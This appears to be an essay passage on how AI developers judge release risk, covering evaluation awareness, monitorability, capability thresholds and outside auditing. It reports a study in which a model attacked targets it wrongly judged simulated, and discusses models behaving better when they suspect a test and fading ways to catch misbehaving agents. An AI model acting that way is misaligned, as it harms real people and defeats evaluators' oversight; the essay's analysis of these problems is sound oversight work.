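Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that attacks only people it takes to be simulated will attack real people whenever it mistakes them for simulated ones. A developer should therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

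Nobody has settled how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A developer could compare runs in which the model suspected a test with similar runs in which it didn't, but the comparison would be rough because there are so few of the latter.

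Anthropic supplements its tests with monitoring during training, reviews of the model's work inside the company, outside testing and research on the model's internal workings, according to Help Net Security. These help because a model doing ordinary work for Anthropic's staff has less reason to suspect a test. But they may be weakening too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are fading, some faster than they expected. If both kinds of evidence weaken as models improve, a developer can't count on one to make up for the other.

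Anthropic believed that the risk was low, but it could not rule out that the model would behave differently in use. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* reports that Anthropic admitted its evaluations can't catch every problem before release. Anthropic also took for granted that most of its earlier argument still held. It is less clear what would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz raises this question about the biology and cybersecurity tests, where scores rose but Anthropic judged the increase too small to matter. Without a threshold named in advance, an outsider can't tell whether any score would have changed the decision.

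Anthropic's policy does give a figure for one threshold, which covers models that double the speed of the company's own AI research. Anthropic said it believed that Mythos 5.2 did not do so. Mowshowitz points out that the company's central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that the speed at least doubled in 32 of 100 repeated calculations. Under the rule for Opus 4, a chance of about a third would surely have been too high for Anthropic to call the model sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic has revised this threshold since 2025, so the old rule may not apply. The day after the release, the company stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

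### Who should decide that the doubt is acceptable

In each of these cases the developer judged its own model, and its financial interests could bias that judgment. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, fears that shareholders' interests will push companies to overlook risks, though he admits that this is partly speculation about what decision-makers are thinking. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and Galetti reports that it postponed a trillion-dollar share offering over safety concerns. Both decisions were costly, but a scandal just before a share offering would also be costly, and a company's interests may not match the public's so well next time.

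Developers also write most of the rules they apply, so a company can raise its own threshold when a model gets close to it. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that such policies were voluntary in the United States, which had no binding regulations on the most advanced systems. California and the EU have since added legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

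Independent testers can correct some of this. AISI, METR (a research group that evaluates AI models) and a company called Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate Anthropic's research, but said it was uncertain. Mowshowitz suspects that METR could run few tests of its own, and its findings rest partly on what Anthropic told it. The version METR tested was an early one, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Independent testing also doesn't stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested, since it may recognise METR's tests as easily as Anthropic's. The August risk report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which might find errors in the argument but is not a disinterested reviewer.

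Besides the testers who examine a model, an auditor could examine the decision about its release. With access to dated records, she could ask Anthropic what result would have stopped the release of Mythos 5.2, and whether anyone had written that down before the tests. She could ask OpenAI which two evaluations Astra did worse on, and whether its successor had to pass the same ones. A model's awareness of being tested doesn't interfere with these questions, because they are about what people did.

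Some audits of this kind may be about to start. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors could begin work a month before they have a common standard. The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor hired by the company she audits has a reason to keep it happy. Accountants face the same temptation, but they work to published standards and can lose their licences.

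Even a good auditor could confirm only that a developer had followed its own rule, and that rule might allow too much risk. Like the hospital's patients, the people who would bear the risk are entitled to a say in how much is acceptable, and neither the developer nor its auditor can speak for them. Public authorities are better placed to set the limit, while developers estimate the risk and outsiders check the estimates. Some people in the industry want something similar. OpenAI says it will argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI committee that oversees safety, goes further. Speaking for himself in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management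 to stop when it matters.
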